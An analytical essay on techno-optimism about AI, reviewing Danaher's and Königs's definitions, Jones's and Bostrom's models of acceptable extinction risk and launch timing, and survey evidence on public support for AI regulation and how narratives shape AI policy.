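The sustainability critique holds that growth uses up resources that will eventually run out. Optimists point out that products need less material than they used to. An aluminium drinks can weighed 85 grams in the 1950s and less than 13 grams in 2011. Critics answer that total use often rises anyway, because people buy more cans. Optimists can also say that growth comes mainly from ideas, which don't run out, or that technology could support an economy that has stopped growing. Danaher leaves this dispute open. (In another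 version of the critique, the universe itself will run down. He has only speculative physics to offer against that, but it is hardly a reason to reject a cancer drug.)

Danaher considers the irrationality critique the most serious. According to this critique, nobody can reliably predict technology more than a few years ahead, because breakthroughs come in bursts and some depend on luck, so confidence about the distant future looks more like faith than knowledge. Danaher accepts this but replies that it counts equally against confident pessimists. His reply is fair, but it shows only that optimists are no less rational than their opponents, and it doesn't give anyone a reason to be optimistic.

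Danaher also largely accepts the insufficiency critique, that technology alone can't make the world good. Many inventions can be used well or badly, and few people would say the nuclear bomb began an age of hope. Societies therefore need institutions that produce ideas, choose among them and put the chosen ones into practice. Markets favor ideas that are profitable, democracies those that are popular and regulators those that fit the rules, but none of them selects specifically for what is good for humanity. An optimist who agrees with Danaher on this has a reason to care about how governments oversee AI.

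Danaher concludes that strong techno-optimism is indefensible but that a modest version, which relies on human agency, can be defended. He argues that technology could help good prevail, and that whether it does depends partly on what people do together. People are more likely to try if they believe they can succeed, so in his view they should cultivate that belief and act on it. He cites psychological studies in support, including some in which patients with HIV or breast cancer tended to do better if they believed they could influence their health.

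Those studies are weak evidence for a claim about whole societies. A patient's belief can change her own habits and stress, but one citizen's optimism about AI has almost no effect on how AI turns out. Accelerationists who think progress is inevitable also can't use this defence, because it assumes that the outcome depends on what people choose.

### Optimism and the odds

The philosopher Peter Königs thinks Danaher chose the wrong definition of techno-optimism. He argues that someone who firmly believes technology will make the world much better is surely a techno-optimist, even if she has never asked whether good outweighs bad overall. Danaher had rejected that kind of definition because mere improvement is too easy to achieve. An extra ice cream every week would make a miserable world slightly better without giving anyone grounds for optimism. Königs replies that the practical question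 is whether to welcome a technology or restrain it, and for that, people need to know only whether it will make things better or worse.

They rarely know this for certain, so Königs defines an optimist as someone who thinks the possible outcomes are favourable overall, given how good or bad each one is and how likely. In one of his examples, a technology has about an 80% chance of doing good and a 20% chance of causing human extinction. Someone who accepts these odds thinks a good result is likely, but Königs counts her as a pessimist because the gamble is worse than doing without the technology.

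Königs's definition suits the debate about AI better than Danaher's. Several of AI's best-known enthusiasts take extinction seriously, so it matters a great deal how likely they think it is. But Königs leaves open how small the risk would have to be before people should welcome superintelligent AI, which depends on how much they stand to gain.

### The largest acceptable risk

The economist Charles Jones built a model to compare the two. The basic idea in Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, is simple. Suppose the future is worth U0 without AI and U1 with it, and that extinction is worth nothing. If AI causes extinction with probability p, then the gamble is worth (1 − p) × U1 on average. This is better than doing without AI as long as p is below

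1 − U0/U1.

If AI would double the value of the future, for example, the largest acceptable risk is 50%.

Deciding how much better AI would make the future is the hard part, since ten times as much money doesn't make life ten times as good. Jones starts from standard estimates of what Americans will pay to avoid a risk of death. These estimates imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year.

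In a simplified case, let today's consumption be 1 and let u(c) be the value of a year lived at consumption level c. We choose units so that u′(1) = 1, so a small amount of extra consumption adds the same amount of value. Setting u(1) = 6 then makes a year of life worth six years' consumption, as in Jones's estimate. Suppose that AI would permanently raise everyone's consumption tenfold, and that without AI nothing would change.

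The answer depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. At a value of 1, which economists call log utility, an extra dollar is worth a tenth as much to someone ten times richer, and at a value of 2 it is worth a hundredth as much.

- With log utility, u(c) = 6 + ln c. This gives u(10) = 8.3, so the largest acceptable risk is 1 − 6/8.3, or about 28%.
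- With a risk aversion of 2, u(c) = 7 − 1/c. This gives u(10) = 6.9, so the largest acceptable risk is 1 − 6/6.9, or about 13%.

The two assumptions give even more different answers when the gains are larger:

| Rise in consumption | Acceptable risk, log utility | Acceptable risk, risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 10% | 8% |
| Tenfold | 28% | 13% |
| Hundredfold | 43% | 14% |
| Unlimited | Anything short of certainty | 14% |

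Log utility, which corresponds to a risk aversion of 1, has no upper limit, so a large enough fortune can outweigh almost any danger. With a risk aversion of 2, a year of life can never be worth more than 7, however rich people become, on a scale where it is worth 6 today. People would be risking the 6 they already have to gain at most 1 more. Jones finds the log result unappealing because it implies that people should accept a 99% chance of extinction in return for unlimited wealth, and he notes that much of economics uses risk aversion values above 1.

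By this arithmetic, a tenfold gain would justify the 20% risk in Königs's example under log utility, but not if risk aversion is 2. People who agree about what AI will do and how dangerous it is could therefore still disagree about whether to welcome it.

### Jones's results and the effect of longer lives

Jones's fuller model usually gives smaller acceptable risks, because it allows for the growth that would happen without AI. He assumes that consumption grows 2% a year without AI and 10% with it, that 1% of people die each year, and that the whole risk of extinction comes when people adopt the technology. He also gives later years somewhat less weight. The table shows the largest acceptable risk in each case.

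| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited wealth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

At a risk aversion of 2, unlimited wealth justifies a risk of 7.1%, half of the 14.3% in the simplified case, because ordinary growth would provide half of the possible gain anyway.

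In the model, longer lives raise the acceptable risk of extinction much more than extra money does. Halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and would raise the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29% for someone with a risk aversion of 2. In the model's units, the future is worth about 325 without AI, 342 with faster growth, and 458 with faster growth and longer lives. Additional years of life lose value much more slowly than additional money. Because ordinary death and extinction both take away years of life, preventing some ordinary deaths can compensate for risking extinction.

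Medicine is therefore the most important part of the optimists' case, and most Americans also expect AI to do good in medical research. But the 29% figure assumes that AI would double lifespans and that nothing else ever would. If ordinary research could double them fifty years later, AI would add less to the value of the future, and the acceptable risk would be lower.

In a second version of the model, people choose how long to run an AI that increases consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. With log utility, they should run it for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should never start, even with log utility. Each year would bring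 a gain worth 10% of consumption, but a 2% chance of losing a year of life worth six times consumption is an expected loss of 12%. Jones calls these yearly risks "completely made up", but they show that a change of one percentage point, far smaller than the disagreements among experts, can reverse the decision.

The model also implies that poor people should accept more risk than rich people, since extra money does more for them. That fits the greater enthusiasm for AI in poorer countries, but not the pattern within the United States, where people with high incomes are more hopeful.

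Jones acknowledges that he leaves out safety research and the option of waiting for it. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include pauses. A correction to the code in August 2025 showed that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

### Does delay cost lives?

Andreessen claims that slowing AI down is a form of murder. A simple way to test this is to count both the people who die during a delay and those it might save. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is between 0.7% and 0.8% of everyone alive.

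Suppose that AI would end all deaths the moment companies released it, which is very generous to Andreessen. If we count only people who are alive now, about 0.75% of them would die during a year's delay. The delay would still be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points, because each point amounts to some 83 million expected deaths.

The exact threshold is a little lower, because some people who die during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway. The table shows how much of the danger a year of safety work would have to remove.

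| Extinction risk if released now | Risk after a year must be below | Share of the danger removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25% | 75% |
| 5% | 4.3% | 14% |
| 20% | 19.4% | 3% |
| 50% | 49.6% | 0.8% |

Whether a delay would cause more deaths than it prevents therefore depends mainly on how dangerous AI is to begin with. If the risk is 1%, safety work would have to remove three-quarters of it in a year to justify a one-year delay, which would be difficult. If the risk is 20%, almost any useful safety research would justify the wait. Andreessen's conclusion makes sense for someone who is confident that the danger is tiny.

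Less generous assumptions about AI's benefits make delay look better. Suppose AI would cure the main diseases of old age but not stop ageing, so that each person who died during the delay lost ten years of life. Extinction would take about 40 years from the average person. A year's delay would then be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by roughly 0.2 percentage points.

A delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk in practice. If only the most careful companies stopped work, less careful ones could take the lead, and the year's delay would end with a more dangerous system.

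### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

Although the philosopher Nick Bostrom is best known for warning about existential risk, he argues against waiting to build superintelligence in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, who might die from the operation but will die from the disease without it.

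Bostrom's simplest calculation uses Jones's formula with years of life as the measure of value. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. The break-even risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Bostrom has since explained that 97% is only the point where life expectancy breaks even, and that the calculation leaves out other important things, such as whether people value their thousandth year as much as their fiftieth.

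His later models include the option of waiting. Safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people go on dying of other causes. These are some of the waiting times that give people now alive the longest life expectancy:

| Starting risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
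| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

When safety research is slow, waiting often achieves too little to be worthwhile, and when it is fast, people don't need to wait long.

Some of these results are very sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. With a 50% starting risk that falls by 1% a year, the best choice is to launch at once. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best choice is again to launch at once.

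The assumption about death rates matters even more. Bostrom turns a life expectancy of 40 years into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which is more than three times the world's actual death rate. Most people alive today are young enough to have decades left, so a short wait would kill far fewer of them than his model implies. In the model, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk has fallen to

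(m0 − m1)/(m0 + k),

where m0 is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m1 is the rate after it, and k is the rate at which safety research reduces the danger. If the danger falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's death rate gives a stopping point of about 19%. The actual death rate gives 6% or 7%. People who start with a 20% risk should therefore wait about ten years, not eight months, even if they care only about those now alive.

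Bostrom's practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He wants developers to move quickly until they can build superintelligence, then pause briefly before releasing it. He expects safety research to go fastest at that point, because researchers could study the real system and use it to help them. In one of his scenarios, developers reach that point in five years. Researchers then reduce the danger at a rate of 70% a year for almost four months and 25% a year for another year, before progress slows. If the risk today is 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years.

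That late burst of progress is an assumption, and there are reasons to doubt it. The UK AI Security Institute has found that newer models are harder to monitor, which could make the final stage of research slower than Bostrom hopes. Companies may also be least willing to pause when they have a finished product and a rival close behind, and Bostrom says the leading developers are only a few months apart. He warns that a bad pause could drive development into secret military projects or turn into a permanent ban, and he does not claim that any pause would be better than none.

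By his reasoning, old and sick people should want superintelligence soonest, because they have the least time to wait. Yet Americans aged 65 and over are the age group least excited about AI. They may doubt that it will lengthen their lives, or they may care about things his calculation leaves out.

### Replies to Bostrom

Much of the criticism concerns what the calculation leaves out. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. They also want, he said, their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom answered that he doesn't believe only existing people matter, and that he was working out one part of a more complicated moral view. He also argues that family concerns roughly cancel out, because a grandmother might accept a delay to protect her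 grandchildren, but they might want to hurry for her sake.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. This is a strong objection to using the calculation to guide policy. Earlier generations had no such technology, but if an alchemist in 1500 had offered them a 4% chance of living for 1,400 years and a 96% chance of extinction, the simple formula would have favoured accepting. Accepting would probably have prevented everyone born since then from existing.

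The surgery comparison has another weakness, because a heart patient decides for herself whether to have the operation. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent, although a few companies could launch superintelligence on everyone's behalf. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. He also suspects that most people would refuse a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1% chance that AI would kill everyone, though he cites no survey. Bostrom holds that people can work out the consequences of a choice without settling who ought to make it. That is true, but consent also affects how much risk is justified, since a risk that a person may reasonably take with her own life can be wrong to impose on somebody else.

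Another participant in the discussion pointed out that Bostrom considers only two outcomes, a very long life and a quick death. If a few people controlled a superintelligence, they could use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude, and longer lives would make that worse.

Readers also asked whether medicine could lengthen lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would justify a longer wait. If medicine lowered the death rate early to the level he expects from superintelligence, people who discount the future only slightly should in some cases wait decades for AI to become safer.

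### When future generations count

Extinction is much worse if future generations count, because it would prevent all of them from existing. Delaying AI is hardly any worse, since later generations would still receive its benefits. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on this view, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced existential risk.

The main danger in waiting is then that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity first. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs that danger against the progress of safety research. If other catastrophes have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, a year's delay is worthwhile when it cuts the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. The threshold is 0.75 points when only people now alive count. Binder was still somewhat surprised to find that accepting a risk of a few per cent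 could be rational for humanity, and that selfish people should accept more.

Even limited concern for future people greatly lengthens the waits in Bostrom's results. One reader reran the basic model assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years, and people could still expect to live about 1,000 years. Every other wait in Bostrom's basic table grew by at least four years.

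Bostrom and Habryka disagree about whether people care that much about future generations. Bostrom points out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on problems such as nuclear waste, and leave debts for later generations. Habryka replies that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. The evidence is mixed, because another reader quoted a survey which found that people don't regard extinction as uniquely bad when asked about it in the most straightforward way.

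Jones found one case in which giving more weight to the future makes people accept more risk. With a risk aversion of 2, the added weight lowers the acceptable risk for unlimited wealth alone from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the added weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because so many future people would enjoy longer lives. Part of this increase comes from faster population growth. In a simpler example, with a constant number of births each year and AI doubling lifespans, the limit is 50%.

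Both figures depend on the assumption that people must choose between AI now and no AI ever. If people could have the same medical advances after thirty years of safety research, almost all the future generations in Jones's calculation would still benefit, and the case for accepting a 50% or 91% risk today would largely disappear.

Accelerationists have a better argument if the present is unusually dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested in 2020 that humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which it can build technologies that might destroy it but isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. In Bostrom's summary of the argument, faster growth could shorten this period and improve humanity's long-run chances, even if it increases near-term danger. The argument supports faster AI development only if the extra wealth reduces the danger by more than AI increases it.

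## Does optimism make people and institutions give less weight to risks?

People who hear only about a technology's benefits tend to judge it less risky, even though they have learned nothing new about its dangers. However, most AI enthusiasts don't oppose regulation. Most Americans who expect AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives want AI companies to meet safety standards. It is harder to establish whether optimism leads governments to neglect risks, because most researchers studying that question have interpreted documents rather than run experiments.

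### The affect heuristic

When people wonder whether a food additive is safe, they more often rely on a general feeling about additives than look up the toxicology. Psychologists call this shortcut the affect heuristic ("affect" means feeling). They use the same feeling to judge how useful additives are, so people who like a technology tend to think it both more useful and safer than people who dislike it do.

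In the real world, risk and benefit probably rise together. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) reason in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that societies ban things that are dangerous and useless, so the dangerous things that remain mostly have large benefits. But people usually judge riskier things to be less beneficial. They see vaccines and X-rays as very beneficial and fairly safe, and cigarettes and food additives as risky with little benefit.

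In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that this pattern was linked to how much a person liked the thing in question. But the result has another possible explanation. People asked about risk may carefully weigh the good against the bad and report the overall balance instead of the risk alone.

To tell the two explanations apart, Finucane's team, which included both men, gave some people too little time to think carefully. They asked 54 psychology students in Australia to rate the risk and the benefit of 23 items, from bicycles to nuclear power plants. 28 students had 5.2 seconds for each rating, and the other 26 had as long as they liked. For each item, the team then calculated the correlation between the students' risk and benefit ratings. A correlation of −1 means the ratings moved in exactly opposite directions, and 0 means they were unrelated.

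The average correlation was −0.12 without a time limit and −0.37 with one. For alcoholic drinks it went from 0.07 to −0.71, and for nuclear power from −0.07 to −0.30. The link became stronger for 19 of the 23 items, as one would expect if hurried people rely more on their feelings. But the groups were small, and the difference between them was only borderline statistically significant when the researchers looked at each student's own ratings across the items.

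In a second experiment, Finucane's team gave people information about either risk or benefit and then measured how they judged both. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with 1,552 people from the United States and Britain. Participants rated the risk and benefit of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on scales from 1 to 10, read a short text about each, and rated them again. The table shows how the rating that the text didn't address changed.

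| What the text described | Average change in the other rating |
|---|---|
| High benefits | Risk fell by 0.62 |
| Low benefits | Risk fell by 0.14 |
| High risks | Benefit fell by 1.01 |
| Low risks | Benefit rose by 0.74 |

Three of the four results fit the affect heuristic. The heuristic also predicts that people who read about low benefits will raise their estimates of risk, but they didn't. If people judge AI the same way, a company that advertises only AI's medical uses will make AI seem slightly safer, but a critic who calls it useless won't make it seem more dangerous. The effect of good news was modest, though, and the researchers measured it immediately after people read the text.

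Efendic and colleagues also point out that their experiment doesn't prove that feelings are responsible. A reader who learns that nuclear power is very useful might instead infer that engineers have worked hard to make it safe. The difference affects the remedy, because giving people more time to think might correct a judgement based on feeling but would do less to correct a false inference.

This kind of shortcut works badly here because AI's benefits and dangers often come from the same ability, such as finding flaws in software.

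### Risk, benefit and approval of AI

Perceived benefit seems to predict approval of AI better than perceived risk does. In the German survey by Philipp Brauner and colleagues, benefits counted for more than risks in the overall judgements of both experts and the public. If people judge the risks and benefits first and then form an overall view, this might suggest that promising benefits wins more approval than reassuring people about dangers. According to the affect heuristic, however, the overall feeling comes first and determines how people judge the risks and benefits. A survey that asks the same people all three questions at about the same time can't show which account is right.

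There is also some evidence that hope about AI's benefits doesn't make every harm look smaller. The Annenberg Public Policy Center grouped Americans by how often they had used AI in the past month, with heavy users defined as those who had used it many times or almost every day.

| View of AI, 2026 | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good for medical research | 31% | 52% | 72% |
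| Good for education and skills | 14% | 23% | 44% |
| Bad for jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Bad for privacy | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Government has regulated too little | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| Government has regulated too much | 13% | 8% | 6% |

Heavy users were far more hopeful than non-users about medicine and education but just as worried about jobs and privacy. If they had judged everything by one general feeling about AI, they would have been less worried about jobs and privacy too. They were less worried about some other harms. For instance, 55% of heavy users expected AI to be bad for children's safety online, compared with 66% of non-users. The affect heuristic may therefore influence people most when they have thought little about a danger, and office workers who use AI every day have probably thought about the risk to their jobs.

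Approving of AI is also different from wanting fewer rules for it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to support regulation, as were people who knew more about AI. Trust in technology companies made no significant difference to support, which is surprising because people who trust the companies would seem to have less reason to want them restrained.

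People who see AI as an opportunity may also support regulation for different reasons than people who see it as a risk. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) compared the two groups. The strongest predictor of seeing AI as an opportunity was the belief that it will make life easier. In this group, support for regulation depended more on people's views of the policies themselves than on ideology. Among people who saw a risk, attitudes were more closely tied to ideology and emotion. If that is right, a well-designed rule has a fair chance of winning over enthusiasts. But the study used a statistical model of survey answers, so it can't show that improving a policy would change anyone's mind.

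### Do stories about catastrophe distract people?

Critics of warnings about human extinction from AI often say that these warnings draw attention away from harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

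In each experiment, three groups of participants read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. They then asked participants how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

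The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed people's answers. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and some of these would look true by chance, so they adjusted their significance tests.

| Rating | Experiment | Change | Significant after adjustment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1–5) | First | +0.28 | Yes |
| The same | Third | +0.25 | Yes |
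| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1–5) | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| The same | Third | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | No |
| The same | Third | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | Borderline |
| The same | Third | +0.11 | No |

Only the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment looks like distraction, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every other row, reading about extinction left people at least as worried about immediate harm as before. All groups still thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and that immediate harm was more likely.

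Hoes and Gilardi give good evidence against the idea that ordinary readers have a fixed amount of worry, so that worrying about extinction leaves less for other risks. They recruited volunteers through an online platform, so the exact averages may not match the public's, but they assigned people to groups at random, which makes comparisons between the groups fairly reliable. They didn't question people again later, so any change over time is unknown. Reading a single set of headlines is also a poor approximation of following the news for several years.

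Institutions could still be distracted even if individuals aren't. A reader can rate two dangers as serious without choosing between them, but an agency with twenty inspectors has to decide where to send them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites a paper in which Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that influential policy agendas have made documented harms less visible.

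*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of the distraction argument into steps: talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful, which increases hype and investment, which draw effort away from present harms. The paper questions each step, arguing that ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment and may also have caused the talk of extinction. More investment also wouldn't necessarily lead anyone to neglect present harms, since companies have a commercial reason to prevent those that damage their brands. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract from present harms, but that distraction would come from lobbying, not from warnings about extinction.

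### Messages about benefits and about China

If good news makes a technology seem safer, and people who see less risk want less regulation, then hopeful stories about AI could weaken support for rules. Hoes and Gilardi were in a position to test this, because they showed one group only AI's benefits and, in the second experiment, asked participants about AI policy. They focus on extinction in their article and don't report that result. This argument is therefore still a reasonable guess, based on experiments about older technologies and a survey about AI.

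They didn't test a message about racing China, so the best evidence on that comes from ordinary polls. In December 2025, Fox News asked about 1,000 registered voters to choose between developing AI carefully and developing it fast to stay ahead of countries like China, and about eight in ten chose careful development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a September 2026 survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. Slightly fewer than half said it was highly important for the government to compete with China on AI, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control. Republicans gave competition with China more weight than Democrats did.

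These polls suggest that the argument about China persuades only a minority of the public, but they don't measure how many minds it changes. To measure that, a pollster would have to ask half the sample about careful development without mentioning China and compare the answers. The wording of the Fox News question also favors careful development, since few people say they are against being careful. Many Americans may not have a settled opinion. When Annenberg asked how AI would affect US competition with China, 5% expected a positive effect, 43% expected a negative one, and 30% weren't sure. Some of the 43% may have meant that China would win, and others that the rivalry would become more dangerous.

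### Do enthusiasts oppose rules?

Most ordinary people who are enthusiastic about AI support safety rules. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of Americans supported requiring companies developing AI to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. In the same poll, 34% expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives.

Given these totals, even if every opponent were an optimist, only about a quarter of optimists (9 out of 34) would oppose the standards. If everyone who gave no opinion were an optimist too, 59% of optimists would still support them. Support among optimists is probably a good deal higher than that, because some opponents must be pessimists. In Annenberg's survey, people who never used AI were about twice as likely as heavy users to say the government had regulated AI too much.

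Fear of extinction explains only part of this support. Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, so at least 13% of Americans, nearly half of those who weren't concerned, supported safety standards. More people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%), and independent standards might help with both.

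Enthusiasts want fewer additional rules than pessimists. In the Annenberg survey from early 2026, people who expected AI's impact to be very positive were 40 percentage points less likely than those who expected a very negative one to say the government had regulated it too little. Going by Annenberg's party figures, party alone would account for only about three points of this gap. Republicans are both more optimistic and more content with current regulation, but the parties differ little in optimism. Optimism, or something closely related to it such as trust in the industry, must account for much of the rest.

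However, while many accelerationists want the government to remove rules, few of the very optimistic people wanted less regulation. The rest may have thought the existing rules were good or known little about them.

Comparisons between countries also give little evidence that enthusiasm for AI goes with lower support for regulating it. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, support for regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States, and lowest, though still substantial, in South Africa and India. China is among the countries most enthusiastic about AI, while Britain and the United States are among the least enthusiastic. Chinese respondents might have been endorsing what their government already does, but even that would show that people can be excited about a technology and want the state to control it.

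Enthusiasts are more divided about speed. In February 2026, 2% of Americans thought AI was advancing too slowly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 63% thought it was too fast, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). A few months later, about 9% of Americans told Pew they were more excited than concerned. Even if everyone who thought AI was advancing too slowly belonged to this group, they would make up less than a quarter of it.

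The Associated Press poll in September found that 64% of respondents said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. The share answering "too slowly" was four times that in Pew's survey, but Pew's respondents could say they weren't sure, and 16% did.

Fewer Americans want to stop AI development than to slow it down. CBS News found in September that Americans wanted to slow it but not stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% said US companies should slow down, and 30% said they should stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. Only 23% chose neither, while 34% expected AI to do more good than harm, so at least three in ten of these optimists wanted companies to slow down or stop.

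Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, regularly uses AI to create assignments. She also wants the government to protect children and privacy, and is frustrated that President Trump opposes regulation. Even some heads of leading AI companies had already called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Trump objected that China would gain an advantage.

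### When optimism counts as realism

Most people want more caution, so public opinion gives governments little reason to neglect AI's risks. If optimism still leads governments to neglect them, that optimism must come from officials and their advisers, or from the way institutions habitually make decisions.

Johanna Ahola-Launonen, a researcher at Aalto University in Finland, argues that optimism about technology often gains authority before anyone has defended it, because people already regard it as the rational position. Aalto University's *What counts as rational in debates about technology is political* summarises her paper, which appeared in the journal *Minerva*.

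Suppose a hospital's board is considering an AI system that decides which emergency patients doctors should see first. The supplier predicts that it will cut waiting times by a fifth, while a senior nurse predicts that it will miss unusual symptoms. Nobody has yet tried the system on the hospital's own patients. If the board puts the supplier's prediction in its budget and files the nurse's under "staff concerns", it has treated the hopeful forecast as realistic and the worried one as emotional, without asking which has better evidence.

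Ahola-Launonen thinks optimists and pessimists both combine evidence with emotions and values, so she doesn't consider pessimists more rational. In her view, some of the boldest hopes for technology resemble religious ideas of salvation more than scientific forecasts. She also thinks which side has the advantage depends on the setting, because the same scepticism can pass for responsible criticism in one institution and for emotional obstruction in another.

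An optimist could object that hopeful forecasts sometimes deserve more trust, as when an engineer who has built twenty safe bridges predicts that the next one will be safe. To show that an institution favours optimism unfairly, researchers would need to compare how it treats hopeful and worrying forecasts that have equally good evidence. They could give officials a prediction of a benefit and a prediction of a harm, both supported by the same kind of small trial, and ask how much more proof the officials would want before acting on each. Ahola-Launonen's argument is an interpretation of how debates work, which an experiment like this could test.

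Her argument also suggests a remedy, which is to decide in advance who has to prove what. Drug regulators require a company to show that its medicine works and is acceptably safe before selling it, rather than relying on their staff to feel the right amount of doubt. The dispute over testing AI models before release is largely about whether AI developers should have the same burden of proof.

### Shared pictures of the future

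The idea of a sociotechnical imaginary explains how an institution could lean towards optimism even if few of its staff are enthusiasts. The scholar Sheila Jasanoff defines it as a shared picture of the future that institutions sustain and leaders act out in public. With a national AI strategy, for example, a minister may announce that AI will transform the economy, and civil servants may then write targets and grant programmes that assume it will, whatever they privately think.

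Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that such pictures shape policy by making some options look reasonable and others unthinkable. They compared one text from each of three camps on four subjects: the future the camp wants, its social values, the role it gives technology, and how much control it thinks people have. They find that Andreessen's manifesto treats concern about inequality or ethics as a sign of ideology or irrationality, and hope as a moral duty, which is close to what Ahola-Launonen describes. This is a fair description of how Andreessen argues, but it doesn't show whether any official who read the manifesto came to care less about risk.

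Bareis and Katzenbach, cited by Oldenburg and Papyshev, studied AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany and found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. They think such promises can reinforce themselves, because governments then need returns on their investments and need to deliver the results they promised. For example, a minister who has promised 5,000 jobs from a new AI centre has a reason to play down a report that the forecast may be wrong. But she may do so to protect her budget and reputation, even if she no longer believes the promise, and documents rarely show whether optimism or self-interest is the motive.

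The most detailed case concerns rivalry rather than optimism. Boine's *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* traces the "AI race" between the United States and China back to Go, a board game with deep cultural importance in China. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google-owned DeepMind, beat the Korean Go champion Lee Sedol. In May 2017 it beat the world's top player, Ke Jie, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, and the authorities banned live coverage. Two months later China published a plan to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

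The investor Kai-Fu Lee called the matches China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. American commentators and then a commission set up by Congress adopted the Cold War comparison. Boine argues that this story made limits on exports and investment seem natural and cooperation on AI safety seem naive. The story may also have been partly self-fulfilling, since a country that fears losing access to foreign technology has more reason to develop its own.

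Boine's sequence of events is plausible, but the order doesn't prove that the story caused the policies. China published its national strategy only two months after Ke Jie lost, so officials had probably begun writing it before the match. Canada had published its own AI strategy that March, without a national humiliation to prompt it. American officials also had other reasons to worry, such as their country's reliance on advanced chips from Taiwan. The comparison with Sputnik may have changed what they wanted to do, or helped them explain to voters what they would have done anyway.

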